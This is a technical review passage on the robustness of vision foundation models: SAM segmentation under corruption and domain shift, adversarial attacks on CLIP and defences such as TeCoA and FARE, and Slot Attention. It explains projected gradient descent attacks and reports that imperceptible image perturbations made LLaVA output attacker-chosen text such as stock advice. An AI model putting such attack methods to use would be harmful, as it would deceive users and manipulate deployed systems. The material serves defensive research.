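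Drawing SAM's box prompts from the true masks rules out detector errors. *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift* reports that with these prompts, SAM's mIoU falls from 74.3 on clean COCO images to an average of 66.7 over 15 kinds of corruption. Fog lowers the score by only about two points, while zoom blur lowers it to 58.8 and reduced contrast to 57.3. After fine-tuning with true masks, SAM scores 74.8 on the low-contrast images, so they still contain most of the information needed for segmentation, but the original model fails to use it.

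SAM was much steadier on CT scans. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (Basu, 2026) applied ten moderate alterations to 1,051 abdominal slices from 41 scans and had SAM outline the spleen. The alterations imitated differences between scanners, such as noise, blur, lower resolution and changed contrast. Basu measured the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas. The mask in the earlier example, which had an IoU of 80/140, or 0.57, has a Dice score of 160/220, or 0.73.

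SAM's Dice score was 0.9145 on the clean slices and between 0.9134 and 0.9221 on the altered ones. The strongest blur gave the highest score, probably because it smoothed out noise already in the scans. Before alteration, 0.67% of slices scored below 0.5, and no alteration raised that share significantly.

The prompts help explain this steadiness. Basu drew each box tightly around the true mask, and for a compact organ, a tight box already shows much of where the mask should be. For a perfectly elliptical object, a mask that filled the whole box would have a Dice score of 0.88. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that moderate changes of scanner do little harm when something else has already located the organ precisely.

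### SAM 3 and CLIP systems under severe corruption

SAM 3, which accepts words as prompts, makes it possible to compare SAM with CLIP on the same task. In open-vocabulary segmentation, the user supplies a list of class names and the system assigns one of them to every pixel. Tran and Shen (2026), in *ActiveSAM*, built a system for this task on SAM 3 without changing its weights. ActiveSAM first looks at a small version of the image to estimate which classes are present, then computes detailed masks for those classes only. They compared it with SegEarth-OV3, another system that uses SAM 3, and with CorrCLIP, which combines CLIP with a DINO encoder and SAM 2. The table gives the average mIoU over six benchmarks, with each corruption at the highest of five standard strengths:

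| Images | ActiveSAM | SegEarth-OV3 | CorrCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.8 | 63.3 | 54.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5 | 44.9 | 16.0 |
| Motion blur | 54.5 | 52.9 | 35.2 |
| JPEG compression | 58.2 | 56.3 | 43.6 |
| Fog | 62.6 | 60.7 | 42.6 |

Under noise, ActiveSAM keeps 74% of its score on clean images, while CorrCLIP keeps 29%. ActiveSAM and the other SAM 3 system lose similar amounts, so most of the robustness comes from SAM 3 rather than from what ActiveSAM adds. It's unclear from this comparison which property of SAM 3 is responsible, because its encoder, training data and training task all differ from CLIP's. CorrCLIP uses SAM 2 and still loses most of its accuracy, so including a segmentation model isn't enough to make a system robust to noise.

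Other CLIP systems may be less fragile than CorrCLIP. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied six kinds of corruption to eight sets of aerial images. SegEarth-OV3's score fell from 53.8 on clean images to 51.8 on corrupted ones, while the score of RSCLIP, a system that uses CLIP and DINO, fell from 40.0 to 35.7. RSCLIP lost more than SegEarth-OV3, but far less than CorrCLIP did under severe noise. The clean and corrupted scores may not be fully comparable, because ActiveSAM scored higher on the corrupted images (50.0) than on the clean ones (47.9).

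### Why a stable model can still be inaccurate

These tests compare a model's score on altered images with its own score on clean ones. A model that scores 0.40 on both clean and blurred images has a perfect relative robustness of 1, although most of its masks are poor. Schiappa and colleagues found that Painter, a general-purpose vision model, had the highest relative robustness on COCO and the lowest accuracy.

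A change of domain can make a model inaccurate before anyone degrades the image. Basu also compared SAM's scores on five medical tasks with published scores for specialist models. SAM again received boxes from the true masks:

| Task | SAM's Dice score | Specialist's Dice score | SAM masks scoring below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen, CT | 0.914 | 0.963 | 0.7% |
| Liver, CT | 0.853 | 0.943 | 2.3% |
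| Kidney tumour, CT | 0.837 | 0.886 | 3.5% |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 0.515 | 0.874 | 39.3% |
| Cell nuclei, stained tissue | 0.396 | 0.790 | 78.4% |

The specialists' scores come from other experiments, so the gaps between their scores and SAM's are approximate. Organs stand out clearly in CT, much as objects do in photographs, and SAM comes close to the specialists there. In the brain scans, it tends to include the swollen tissue around the tumour. Basu tested stability only on the spleen, SAM's best task, and the result doesn't carry over to the brain scans.

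The low score for nuclei may be partly due to the prompt. Basu's procedure draws one box around the full extent of the true mask. If it was also used on the tissue images, which contain many separate nuclei, the box would enclose most of the image without singling out any nucleus.

Raw scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because some objects are easier to outline than others. A better measure of domain shift is how much SAM improves after fine-tuning on true masks from the same domain. *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift* gives these mIoU scores with box prompts:

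| Images | Original SAM | Fine-tuned on true masks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 74.3 | 81.5 | 7.2 |
| Polyps in the bowel (Kvasir-SEG) | 81.6 | 85.9 | 4.3 |
| Cluttered objects for robots (OCID) | 86.4 | 91.2 | 4.9 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 66.7 | 81.6 | 14.9 |
| Camouflaged objects (CAMO) | 62.7 | 79.2 | 16.5 |
| Camouflaged animals (CHAMELEON) | 51.3 | 78.1 | 26.7 |

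By this measure, the medical images of polyps are no harder for SAM than everyday photographs. Skin lesions and camouflage are much harder. The COCO row shows that part of the gain from fine-tuning is unrelated to unfamiliar images. SAM sometimes leaves out a girl's hair or a pizza's toppings because they contrast strongly with the rest of the person or pizza, and fine-tuning trains it to follow what COCO's annotators counted as one object.

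### Rough prompts

The tests that found the 18-point gap between boxes and points on COCO used the smallest rectangle around the true mask as the box, and five random positions on the object and five off it as the points. The polygon had one corner for every 20 pixels of the object's perimeter, with a minimum of three. A box bounds the object on all four sides, while ten points leave most of its outline unspecified.

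Prompting SAM with points instead of boxes lowers its mIoU by 19 percentage points on polyps but only about 3 on COD10K, a large set of camouflaged animals. Fine-tuning with boxes adds only 4.3 points on polyps, so a better prompt would help SAM more there than changing the encoder.

SAM's results with polygons are less predictable. A polygon describes an object's shape in more detail than a box, yet SAM does worse with polygons on COCO, so a more detailed prompt doesn't guarantee a better mask. On polyps, the original SAM scored 54.0 with polygons in the first paper and 76.3 when the same research group repeated the test in 2025. The group used the same method to draw the polygons both times, and the scores with boxes hardly changed.

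All these prompts come from true masks, so they are more accurate than most prompts in practice. A user might draw a box that cuts off a leg or includes a second animal. These experiments don't measure how quickly accuracy falls as boxes become looser.

The wording of a text prompt is another source of error in SAM 3. The model scores each phrase separately, so a cyclist can match both "rider" and "person", and taking the higher score often gives the broader label. Tran and Shen reduced this problem by comparing the pattern of scores at each pixel with typical patterns for each class. This raised mIoU on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, from 69.7 to 73.0. They also rewrote run-together names such as "windowpane" as ordinary words and added related terms, which raised the score on one version of the Pascal VOC benchmark from 79.0 to 83.4.

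Song and colleagues added descriptions of each class to the prompts for aerial images, such as other names for a building or its roof. They kept a description only if it helped SAM 3 find new regions without overriding confident predictions for other classes, which they could check without labels. On four datasets, the average mIoU rose from 55.6 to 58.2. Added descriptions can also make results worse. On iSAID, an aerial dataset of small objects, a version without these safeguards scored 20.6 instead of 35.1.

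### WeSAM: adapting SAM without full masks

Fine-tuning on true masks works but requires people to draw them. WeSAM, proposed in *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift*, needs only a box, a few points or a polygon for each object in the new images, and none of SAM's original training data. It uses self-training, in which a model predicts masks for new images and then learns from its own predictions.

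WeSAM runs three copies of SAM's image encoder. The anchor keeps SAM's original weights throughout. The teacher and the student share a second set of weights, which training changes. The anchor and the teacher receive a lightly altered version of each image, and the student receives a strongly altered one. All three copies get the same prompt, taken from the weak label, and each produces a mask. WeSAM then adds up three penalties:

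total loss = self-training loss + anchor loss + contrastive loss

WeSAM's self-training loss compares the student's mask with a binary mask made from the teacher's probabilities, in which every pixel above 0.5 counts as part of the object. It penalises poor overlap between the two masks and adds a focal loss, which gives most weight to the pixels the student gets most wrong. The student is given the harder image, so it has to learn features that still work after the alteration.

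Self-training alone is unstable. Suppose the teacher's mask for a spider on a tree includes a strip of bark. The student learns to include the bark, and because the teacher shares the student's weights, the teacher's next mask is likely to include it too. The two masks then match, so the self-training loss is low even though the mask is wrong. Researchers call this build-up of errors confirmation bias.

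The anchor loss limits it by comparing both masks with a third one that cannot drift:

anchor loss = 0.5 · D(student, anchor) + 0.5 · D(teacher, anchor),

where D is one minus the Dice score of the two masks. If the student and the teacher start to include more and more bark, their overlap with the anchor's mask shrinks and the penalty grows. WiSE-FT also uses the original model to limit what fine-tuning can change, but it averages the weights afterwards, while WeSAM applies the restraint during training. The anchor can't correct an error that the original SAM makes as well. In that case it pulls the student back towards the error.

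The contrastive loss acts on the encoder's features instead of the masks. For each object, WeSAM averages the feature vectors inside the mask, once for the anchor and once for the teacher. It raises the similarity between an object's two averages and lowers the similarity between averages from different objects, much as CLIP does with images and captions.

WeSAM also restricts which weights can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix θ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

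new weights = θ + A · B

If θ is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 4, which WeSAM uses, A has four columns and B has four rows, so together they contain only 6,144 numbers. On COCO with box prompts, LoRA scored higher (80.1) than training the whole encoder (78.5) or the mask decoder (76.8).

### How well WeSAM works

An experiment on COCO added the parts of WeSAM one at a time:

| Version | Boxes | Points | Polygons |
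|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAM | 74.3 | 56.4 | 65.4 |
| Self-training alone | 58.9 | 32.5 | 55.0 |
| Self-training and contrastive loss | 63.0 | 22.9 | 56.9 |
| Self-training and anchor | 79.7 | 57.3 | 70.5 |
| All three losses | 80.1 | 62.1 | 72.3 |
| All three losses, without weak labels | 76.2 | 47.6 | 70.4 |

Self-training makes SAM much worse unless the anchor is included. With the anchor and box prompts, SAM scores within two points of what it reaches after fine-tuning on true masks. The contrastive loss helps mainly with point prompts, and only when the anchor is present. In the last row, WeSAM generated its training prompts from a regular grid of points rather than from weak labels. This still improved results with boxes and polygons but made them worse with points, so the weak labels matter most when the test prompt is least precise.

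The largest gain was on CHAMELEON with point prompts, where mIoU rose from 39.4 to 74.0, although that test set has only 74 images. On corrupted COCO images, the average rose from 66.7 to 71.1. The adapted model also becomes more specialised in the type of prompt used in training. After training with boxes, it scored 52.3 with points, below the original SAM's 54.8.

In *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Models via Weakly-Supervised and Unsupervised Adaptation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) repeated most of the tests while developing WeSAM++, an extended version of WeSAM. WeSAM scored 77.7 on COCO with box prompts, a gain of 3.4 points compared with 5.8 in the earlier experiment. On low-contrast images, the original SAM scored 58.2, WeSAM 50.3 and WeSAM++ 47.4, so adaptation can make SAM worse even with the anchor. This may be because the original SAM already does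 badly on these images, so both the teacher and the anchor supply poor masks. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, WeSAM still improved on the original SAM by 3.2 points.

WeSAM has no explicit representation of objects or relations, so it is a natural baseline for later methods that add slots or graphs to SAM. Those methods need to beat it with the same prompts and weak labels. Differences of two or three points between scores from separate papers mean little, since WeSAM's own results vary by that much.

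### How SAM 3 adapts to new domains

The newest generation still needs adaptation. Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026), in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, fine-tuned SAM 3 with true masks on five datasets. They used boxes as prompts for the medical scans and class names for the other two datasets. The table gives Dice scores:

| Images | Original SAM 3 | LoRA | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, CT | 0.790 | 0.865 | 0.860 |
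| Blood vessels, CT | 0.225 | 0.610 | 0.599 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, MRI | 0.181 | 0.869 | 0.861 |
| Materials in photographs | 0.507 | 0.716 | 0.680 |
| Land cover from the air | 0.541 | 0.615 | 0.630 |

SAM 3 missed most of the lesions and vessels despite receiving accurate boxes for them, so rough prompts can't explain those failures. LoRA trained only about 0.5% as many weights as full fine-tuning but did better on four of the five datasets. The two methods also reached different solutions. On the colon scans, LoRA made almost all its changes in the image encoder, while full fine-tuning concentrated its changes in the mask decoder. This comparison of weight changes covers only the attention layers, which are the ones LoRA could change.

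Kazakov and colleagues then tested the adapted models under a further shift, training them on aerial images of cities and testing them on images of the countryside. All versions lost accuracy. Full fine-tuning gave the highest score on the countryside, while LoRA lost the least relative to its score on cities. As with effective robustness in CLIP, the model with the smallest drop was not the most accurate. In the opposite direction, models trained on the countryside scored higher on cities than on the countryside. The original SAM 3 also scored higher on the city images, so this rise doesn't mean that the shift helped.

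### Whether SAM's confidence tracks its errors

Inaccurate masks would do less harm if users knew where they were likely to be wrong, but SAM gives only one IoU estimate for each whole mask. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* by modifying SAM 2, the model between SAM and SAM 3, to estimate uncertainty for every pixel. Their mask decoder does this by predicting a range of values for its internal features instead of single values. They trained the model on MOSE, a set of videos with crowded scenes, and tested it on 23 other datasets with three clicks per object.

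They then checked small areas of each mask. An area passes if the mask is right and the uncertainty is low, or if the mask is wrong and the uncertainty is high. On MOSE, 86.9% of areas passed. On the 23 new datasets, the average was 55.4%, compared with about 50% if uncertainty were unrelated to error. An area can fail because the model is too cautious or too confident, and Zhou and colleagues found that on some datasets the model was uncertain about correct masks. They tested their own decoder, so the result doesn't establish how badly SAM's built-in estimate fails.

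The proposed remedy, RUAC, trains two additional networks to make images harder to segment. One changes the colours of objects, the other slightly warps their shapes, and the segmentation model learns from the altered images. Agreement between uncertainty and errors on the new datasets rose to 63.7%. The mismatch between stated confidence and the actual frequency of errors fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, where 0 is perfect.

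RUAC also improved the masks, but most of the gain over SAM 2 came from ordinary fine-tuning. SAM 2 scored 67.8 over the 23 datasets on an average of overlap and boundary accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on MOSE raised the score to 79.7, and RUAC reached 81.6. Training the modified decoder on images with added random noise gave 80.8.

The uncertainty maps are of limited practical use so far. When Zhou and colleagues used them to delete doubtful fragments from the masks automatically, the score fell by 0.28 points without RUAC's training and rose by 0.09 points with it.

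## How small adversarial changes defeat CLIP, and how fine-tuning protects it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, chosen to cause a model to make a mistake. CLIP performs well on sketches and objects in unusual poses, but it classifies almost no adversarially perturbed images correctly. Fine-tuning on perturbed images restores part of the lost accuracy but somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

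### What a bound of 2/255 means

A digital photograph normally stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a bound of 2/255, the attacker can raise or lower each number by at most 2, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for CLIP, contains 150,528 of these numbers, and the attacker can change each one separately. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, while a user who looks closely might notice changes of 4/255.

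For an image x and a bound ε, the attacker looks for an image z such that

|zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i,

and CLIP matches z with the wrong class. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker calculates for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and moves all the values slightly in the harmful direction. Any value that has gone beyond the bound returns to the limit. Attackers need the model's weights for this calculation, which makes PGD a white-box attack.

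### Why robustness to natural shifts doesn't protect CLIP

Adversarial changes, unlike natural shifts, are chosen to exploit CLIP's particular weaknesses. A simplified calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that changing any of an image's 150,528 colour values by one level moves a class score by the same tiny amount, up or down. Random changes would mostly cancel out, and their typical total would be about 388 times that amount, the square root of 150,528. An attacker who picks the right direction for each value makes all the changes add up, so the total is about 388 times larger than the typical random total.

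Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP with a conventional ImageNet classifier that has the same type of image encoder. The attacks had a bound of 8/255:

| Test | CLIP | Conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and similar) | 77.8% | 50.9% |
| Attack designed against a different model | 64.6% | 80.2% |
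| Attack that uses only the model's outputs | 42.8% | 75.5% |
| Attack that uses the model's weights | 0% | 0.7% |

Perturbations designed for another model did CLIP little harm, but those designed for CLIP itself made it misclassify every image. For half of the images, this took a change of only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. The conventional classifier also failed, but fooling it typically took changes about four times as large.

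### TeCoA: training on attacked images with labels

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder and leaves the text encoder unchanged. In each training step, TeCoA attacks a batch of labelled ImageNet images using the encoder's current weights. It then compares each attacked image z with the texts for all ImageNet classes and minimises

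−log [ exp cos(φ(z), t_y) / Σₖ exp cos(φ(z), tₖ) ],

where φ(z) is the image vector, tₖ is the text vector for class k, and y is the correct class. This has the same form as CLIP's original training loss, with class names in place of captions. The next step attacks the updated encoder, so the attacks adapt as the model improves. Over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, the method raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack by more than 31 points.

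Schlarmann and colleagues identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains only with ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the vectors that CLIP needs for other classes. It also uses only the angle between vectors, so their lengths can change freely. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it matters to other systems that take CLIP's vectors as input.

### FARE: keeping the original vectors

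Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) to avoid both problems. It needs no labels or texts, because the original CLIP encoder supplies the target. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the copy being trained, the loss for an image x is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², taken over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

FARE first computes the original encoder's vector for the clean image. It then uses PGD to find the allowed perturbation that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original one, and adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. WeSAM similarly uses an unchanged copy of SAM, called the anchor, to limit drift during self-training.

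In the earlier toy example, the photograph of a cow in a pasture had the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). An attack might move it to (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), a squared distance of 0.80 from the original, and CLIP would label the image "boat". If training brings the attacked image's vector to (0.76, 0.57, 0.31), the squared distance falls to about 0.10 and "cow" is again the closest text.

The loss also protects accuracy on clean images. The unaltered image is one of the allowed choices of z, so the loss can be small only if the new encoder gives the clean image nearly its original vector. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosine with any text then changes by at most

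2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖.

For example, if the new vector differs from the old one by 5% of its length, the cosine with any text's vector changes by at most 0.1, even for class names that never appeared in training.

It also explains why FARE can replace the original CLIP encoder inside a vision-language model, a system that passes CLIP's image vectors to a language model to answer questions or write captions. Developers train the connection between the encoder and the language model on CLIP's original vectors. FARE produces nearly the same vectors, including their lengths, so the connection and the language model can stay as they are. The guarantee covers only the single vector that summarises the whole image, because FARE's loss ignores the patch vectors, which represent small regions of it. Models such as LLaVA use the patch vectors too, so the evidence that replacement works for them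 comes from experiments.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet for two passes through the data, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They trained one version of each method with a bound of 2/255 and another with 4/255. The table gives average accuracy over 13 datasets that the fine-tuning did not use:

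| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE scores about seven points higher than TeCoA on clean images, but the two methods are much closer under attack. At 4/255, FARE leads by half a point, but only because of a two-class dataset of tissue images on which even the original CLIP does little better than guessing. Without that dataset, both average about 31%. On ImageNet, TeCoA does better with and without an attack because it was trained on ImageNet's labels.

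Both methods improve accuracy under attack but reduce it on clean images. Training FARE with the larger bound raises its accuracy under the stronger attack by 12 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 6. One common explanation is that a robust model must give the same answer for every image within the bound, so it has to ignore faint cues that an attacker could reverse, even if they help on ordinary images. The loss in clean accuracy varies greatly between tasks. With the larger bound, FARE's clean accuracy falls from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images.

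The TeCoA scores come from models that Schlarmann and colleagues trained themselves, so they checked their version against the one Mao and colleagues had released. With a smaller encoder and a bound of 1/255, both versions scored 38.2% under attack, and the new version scored 53.1% on clean images compared with 50.3% for the original, so retraining did not put TeCoA at a disadvantage. FARE scored 60.5% on clean images and 38.0% under the same attack, but only 2.9% at 4/255, because an encoder trained for a small bound offers little protection against larger changes.

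Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 stopped attackers from making LLaVA produce a sentence of their choice, such as advice to sell stocks. In 150 trials at each bound, the attacks always succeeded with the original encoder and never with either replacement. The FARE encoder lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about clean images from 74.5% to 68.3%, but raised its accuracy under attack at 4/255 from zero to 30.5%. FARE still describes an image with the same kind of vectors as CLIP, without explicit objects or relations, so FARE alone is the natural baseline for methods that add relation tokens to it.

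### Why the attack must take the defence into account

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. When Schlarmann and colleagues cut their attack on an undefended LLaVA from 10,000 steps to 500, its success rate at a perturbation limit of 2/255 fell from 100% to 59.3%.

An attack can also fail because the attacker didn't account for the defence. FARE and TeCoA avoid this problem because they change the model's weights, and the attacker works with the new weights. Test-time defences leave the weights unchanged and correct each image, or its vector, when the model is used. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced this approach for CLIP in 2025. The user adds their own perturbation to the image, chosen to move its vector as far as possible from where the attack left it. *FPT-Noise* (2025) builds on this idea and assumes that attackers know CLIP's weights but not the user's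 defence.

A result in *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) shows the problem with such tests. The defence compares an image's vector with those of flipped and rotated copies. If the differences all point the same way, it treats the image as attacked and shifts the vector in that direction. Over 13 datasets, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy on images attacked at 4/255, but only about 60% on clean images.

An attack should not make a classifier more accurate. It probably does here because the attacker uses the true label to choose how to change the image, and ATAC can recover information about the label from that change. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in this kind of attack. They report that it still does better than other test-time defences against attacks designed to counter it, but the 80.9% does not measure its accuracy against those attacks.

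The comparison also makes fine-tuning look weaker than it can be. FARE averaged only 4.1% in the same test, with a smaller encoder than in the table above. Schlarmann and colleagues' own model of that size, trained at 4/255, reached 21.9% on a different mix of datasets.

In an informed attack, the attacker looks for changes that raise the error of the whole system, including the defence's correction, and averages over several runs if the defence adds random noise. This would matter for the defence in *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), which adds weak and strong noise to an image and measures how much further the strong noise moves the vector. It also checks whether slight spatial changes alter the predicted probabilities. If the combined score passes a threshold, ReACT-CLIP corrects the vector, with a stronger correction the more the strong noise moved it.

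ReACT-CLIP keeps about 60% accuracy under perturbations from 1/255 to 16/255, but Malik and colleagues create the attacks before the defence acts. An attacker who knows about the defence could search for images that fool CLIP while keeping the score below the threshold that triggers the correction. The 60% therefore isn't comparable with FARE's results.

### The newest defences

Several methods from 2026 improve on FARE through fine-tuning. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE at 1/255. *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports a gain of 11.95% over earlier methods across 16 datasets. These gains may depend on the training data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the text-guided method was trained on a small,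 low-resolution subset of ImageNet, and that the same settings worked less well on full ImageNet.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a classification dataset such as ImageNet departs too far from CLIP's original training, which weakens the encoder and limits how well robustness transfers to new tasks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) starts from image encoders that are already robust and trains one layer to map their vectors into CLIP's space. In tests with perturbations of 1/255, the encoders adversarially trained at large scale were consistently more robust than the others.

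Clean accuracy has also improved. In October 2026, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reported higher clean accuracy than FARE on most of its test datasets. Using a larger encoder can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied FARE to a larger CLIP model at 2/255. The model's ImageNet accuracy on clean images fell only from 77.2% to 76.8%. Its accuracy under attack rose from zero to 48.4%, so changes that people can't see still lower its accuracy by 28 points.

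### The text encoder is brittle too

An attacker can also change the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted FARE to CLIP's text encoder in a method called LEAF, which trains the encoder to give a misspelled sentence nearly the same vector as the original. To find a harmful misspelling, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position where the space moves the vector most, and tries 50 random characters there. It rejects changes that create a new English word, since those could change the meaning.

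The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on AG-News, a set of news texts that CLIP sorts by topic. The image attack has a bound of 2/255, and the text attack changes one character:

| Fine-tuned encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
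| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning one of CLIP's encoders, image or text, protects only that encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that change the image and the text together, which could be more effective than changing only one.

Harmless changes in wording also affect CLIP. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) searched about a million video frames with 190 queries, then repeated the searches with slightly altered queries. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the rankings most. But some of these changes move the query's vector a long way, so they divided the change in ranking by the distance the vector moved. By this measure, trivial edits, such as those to punctuation and capital letters, had the largest effect. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query could change the results. A model trained with LEAF was among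 the most stable, but paraphrases still changed its rankings.

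## Splitting an image into objects with slots

FARE and similar defences make CLIP's vectors harder to disturb, but CLIP still summarises the whole image in a single vector. An object-centric model describes an image with several vectors, each meant to represent one object. Slot Attention is the most common way to produce these vectors. Whether it makes a model more robust depends on how cleanly it separates the objects and how the rest of the model uses the vectors.

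### What counts as an object-centric representation

*Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2021) defines an object-centric representation as a set of vectors, one for each object, that a model learns without labels. Each vector should contain its object's location and useful information about properties such as colour and shape. The vectors share one format, so the same small network can read any of them, and their order has no meaning.

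A segmentation mask meets only half of this definition, because it marks which pixels belong to the cow but doesn't describe the cow. Slot models usually produce a mask for each slot as well, and researchers often judge the slots by those masks.

A disentangled vector has separate entries for separate properties, such as colour and size. This works well for one object. If the scene contains a red cube and a blue sphere, the vector has to include two colours and two shapes, and it needs some convention for which colour goes with which shape. Listing the objects in a fixed order would solve this, but objects in a scene have no inherent order.

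Dense features don't group patches into objects. DINOv2 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches. A cow that covers 60 of them is represented by 60 vectors, and nothing marks these as parts of one animal.

### How Slot Attention works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a module that turns N patch vectors into K slots. Each slot starts as a random vector drawn from the same normal distribution, which has a learned mean and spread. Because the slots share this distribution, any slot can hold any object, and users can change the number of slots after training.

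The module then computes a score for every pair of patch xᵢ and slot sⱼ:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D,

where k and q are learned linear transformations and D is the length of the vectors they produce. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp Mᵢⱼ / Σₗ exp Mᵢₗ, with the sum taken over all slots l.

The shares of each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if others lose some. Researchers call this competition between slots. Most attention mechanisms make the shares add up to 1 across the inputs instead, which would let two slots both concentrate on the cow while no slot covered the sand.

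Each slot next receives the weighted mean of the patches, using its shares as weights:

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ,

where v is another learned transformation. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of an old value to keep, combines uⱼ with the old slot to give the new one. Locatello and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times.

Suppose that an image has three patches and the model has two slots, which happen to start at A = (0.6, 0.4) and B = (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the learned transformations and the division by √D:

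| Patch | Vector | Score with A | Score with B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's head | (4, 0) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 69% | 31% |
| Cow's body | (3, 1) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 60% | 40% |
| Sand | (0, 4) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 31% | 69% |

Slot A's shares add up to 1.60. The first entry of its weighted mean is (0.69 · 4 + 0.60 · 3 + 0.31 · 0) / 1.60 = 2.85, and the second is 1.15. Slot B's mean is (1.74, 2.26). If these means simply replace the old slots, the next round gives slot A 99% of the head, 90% of the body and 1% of the sand. The small random difference between the slots has grown, so that slot A now covers mostly the cow and slot B mostly the beach.

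The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. The main difference is that Slot Attention learns how to measure similarity and update the centres.

### Learning objects by reconstruction

Slot Attention can learn without labeled masks because it trains with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the slots. The decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask. At every pixel, a softmax makes the masks add up to 1, and the rebuilt image is the sum of the pictures weighted by their masks. The training loss is the squared difference between this image and the original. A few small slots cannot store every pixel, so the model has to learn an efficient way to divide the scene among them.

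In simple scenes, that division follows the objects. Locatello and colleagues tested Slot Attention on CLEVR, a set of rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They measured the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings of the same pixels and is 0 for a chance-level match and 100% for a perfect one. With background pixels excluded, Slot Attention scored 98.8% on scenes with up to six objects. When they replaced it with an ordinary network that produced the slots in a fixed order, the score fell to 60.4%. Slot Attention also did well on scenes with up to ten objects when they gave it 11 slots instead of 7.

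Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, found that Slot Attention fails on photographs, dividing COCO images into regions unrelated to their content. They attribute this to the pixel loss, which a model can reduce quickly by getting the colours roughly right. Colour separates the objects in simple rendered scenes, but in photographs a single object, such as a black and white cow, can have several colours.

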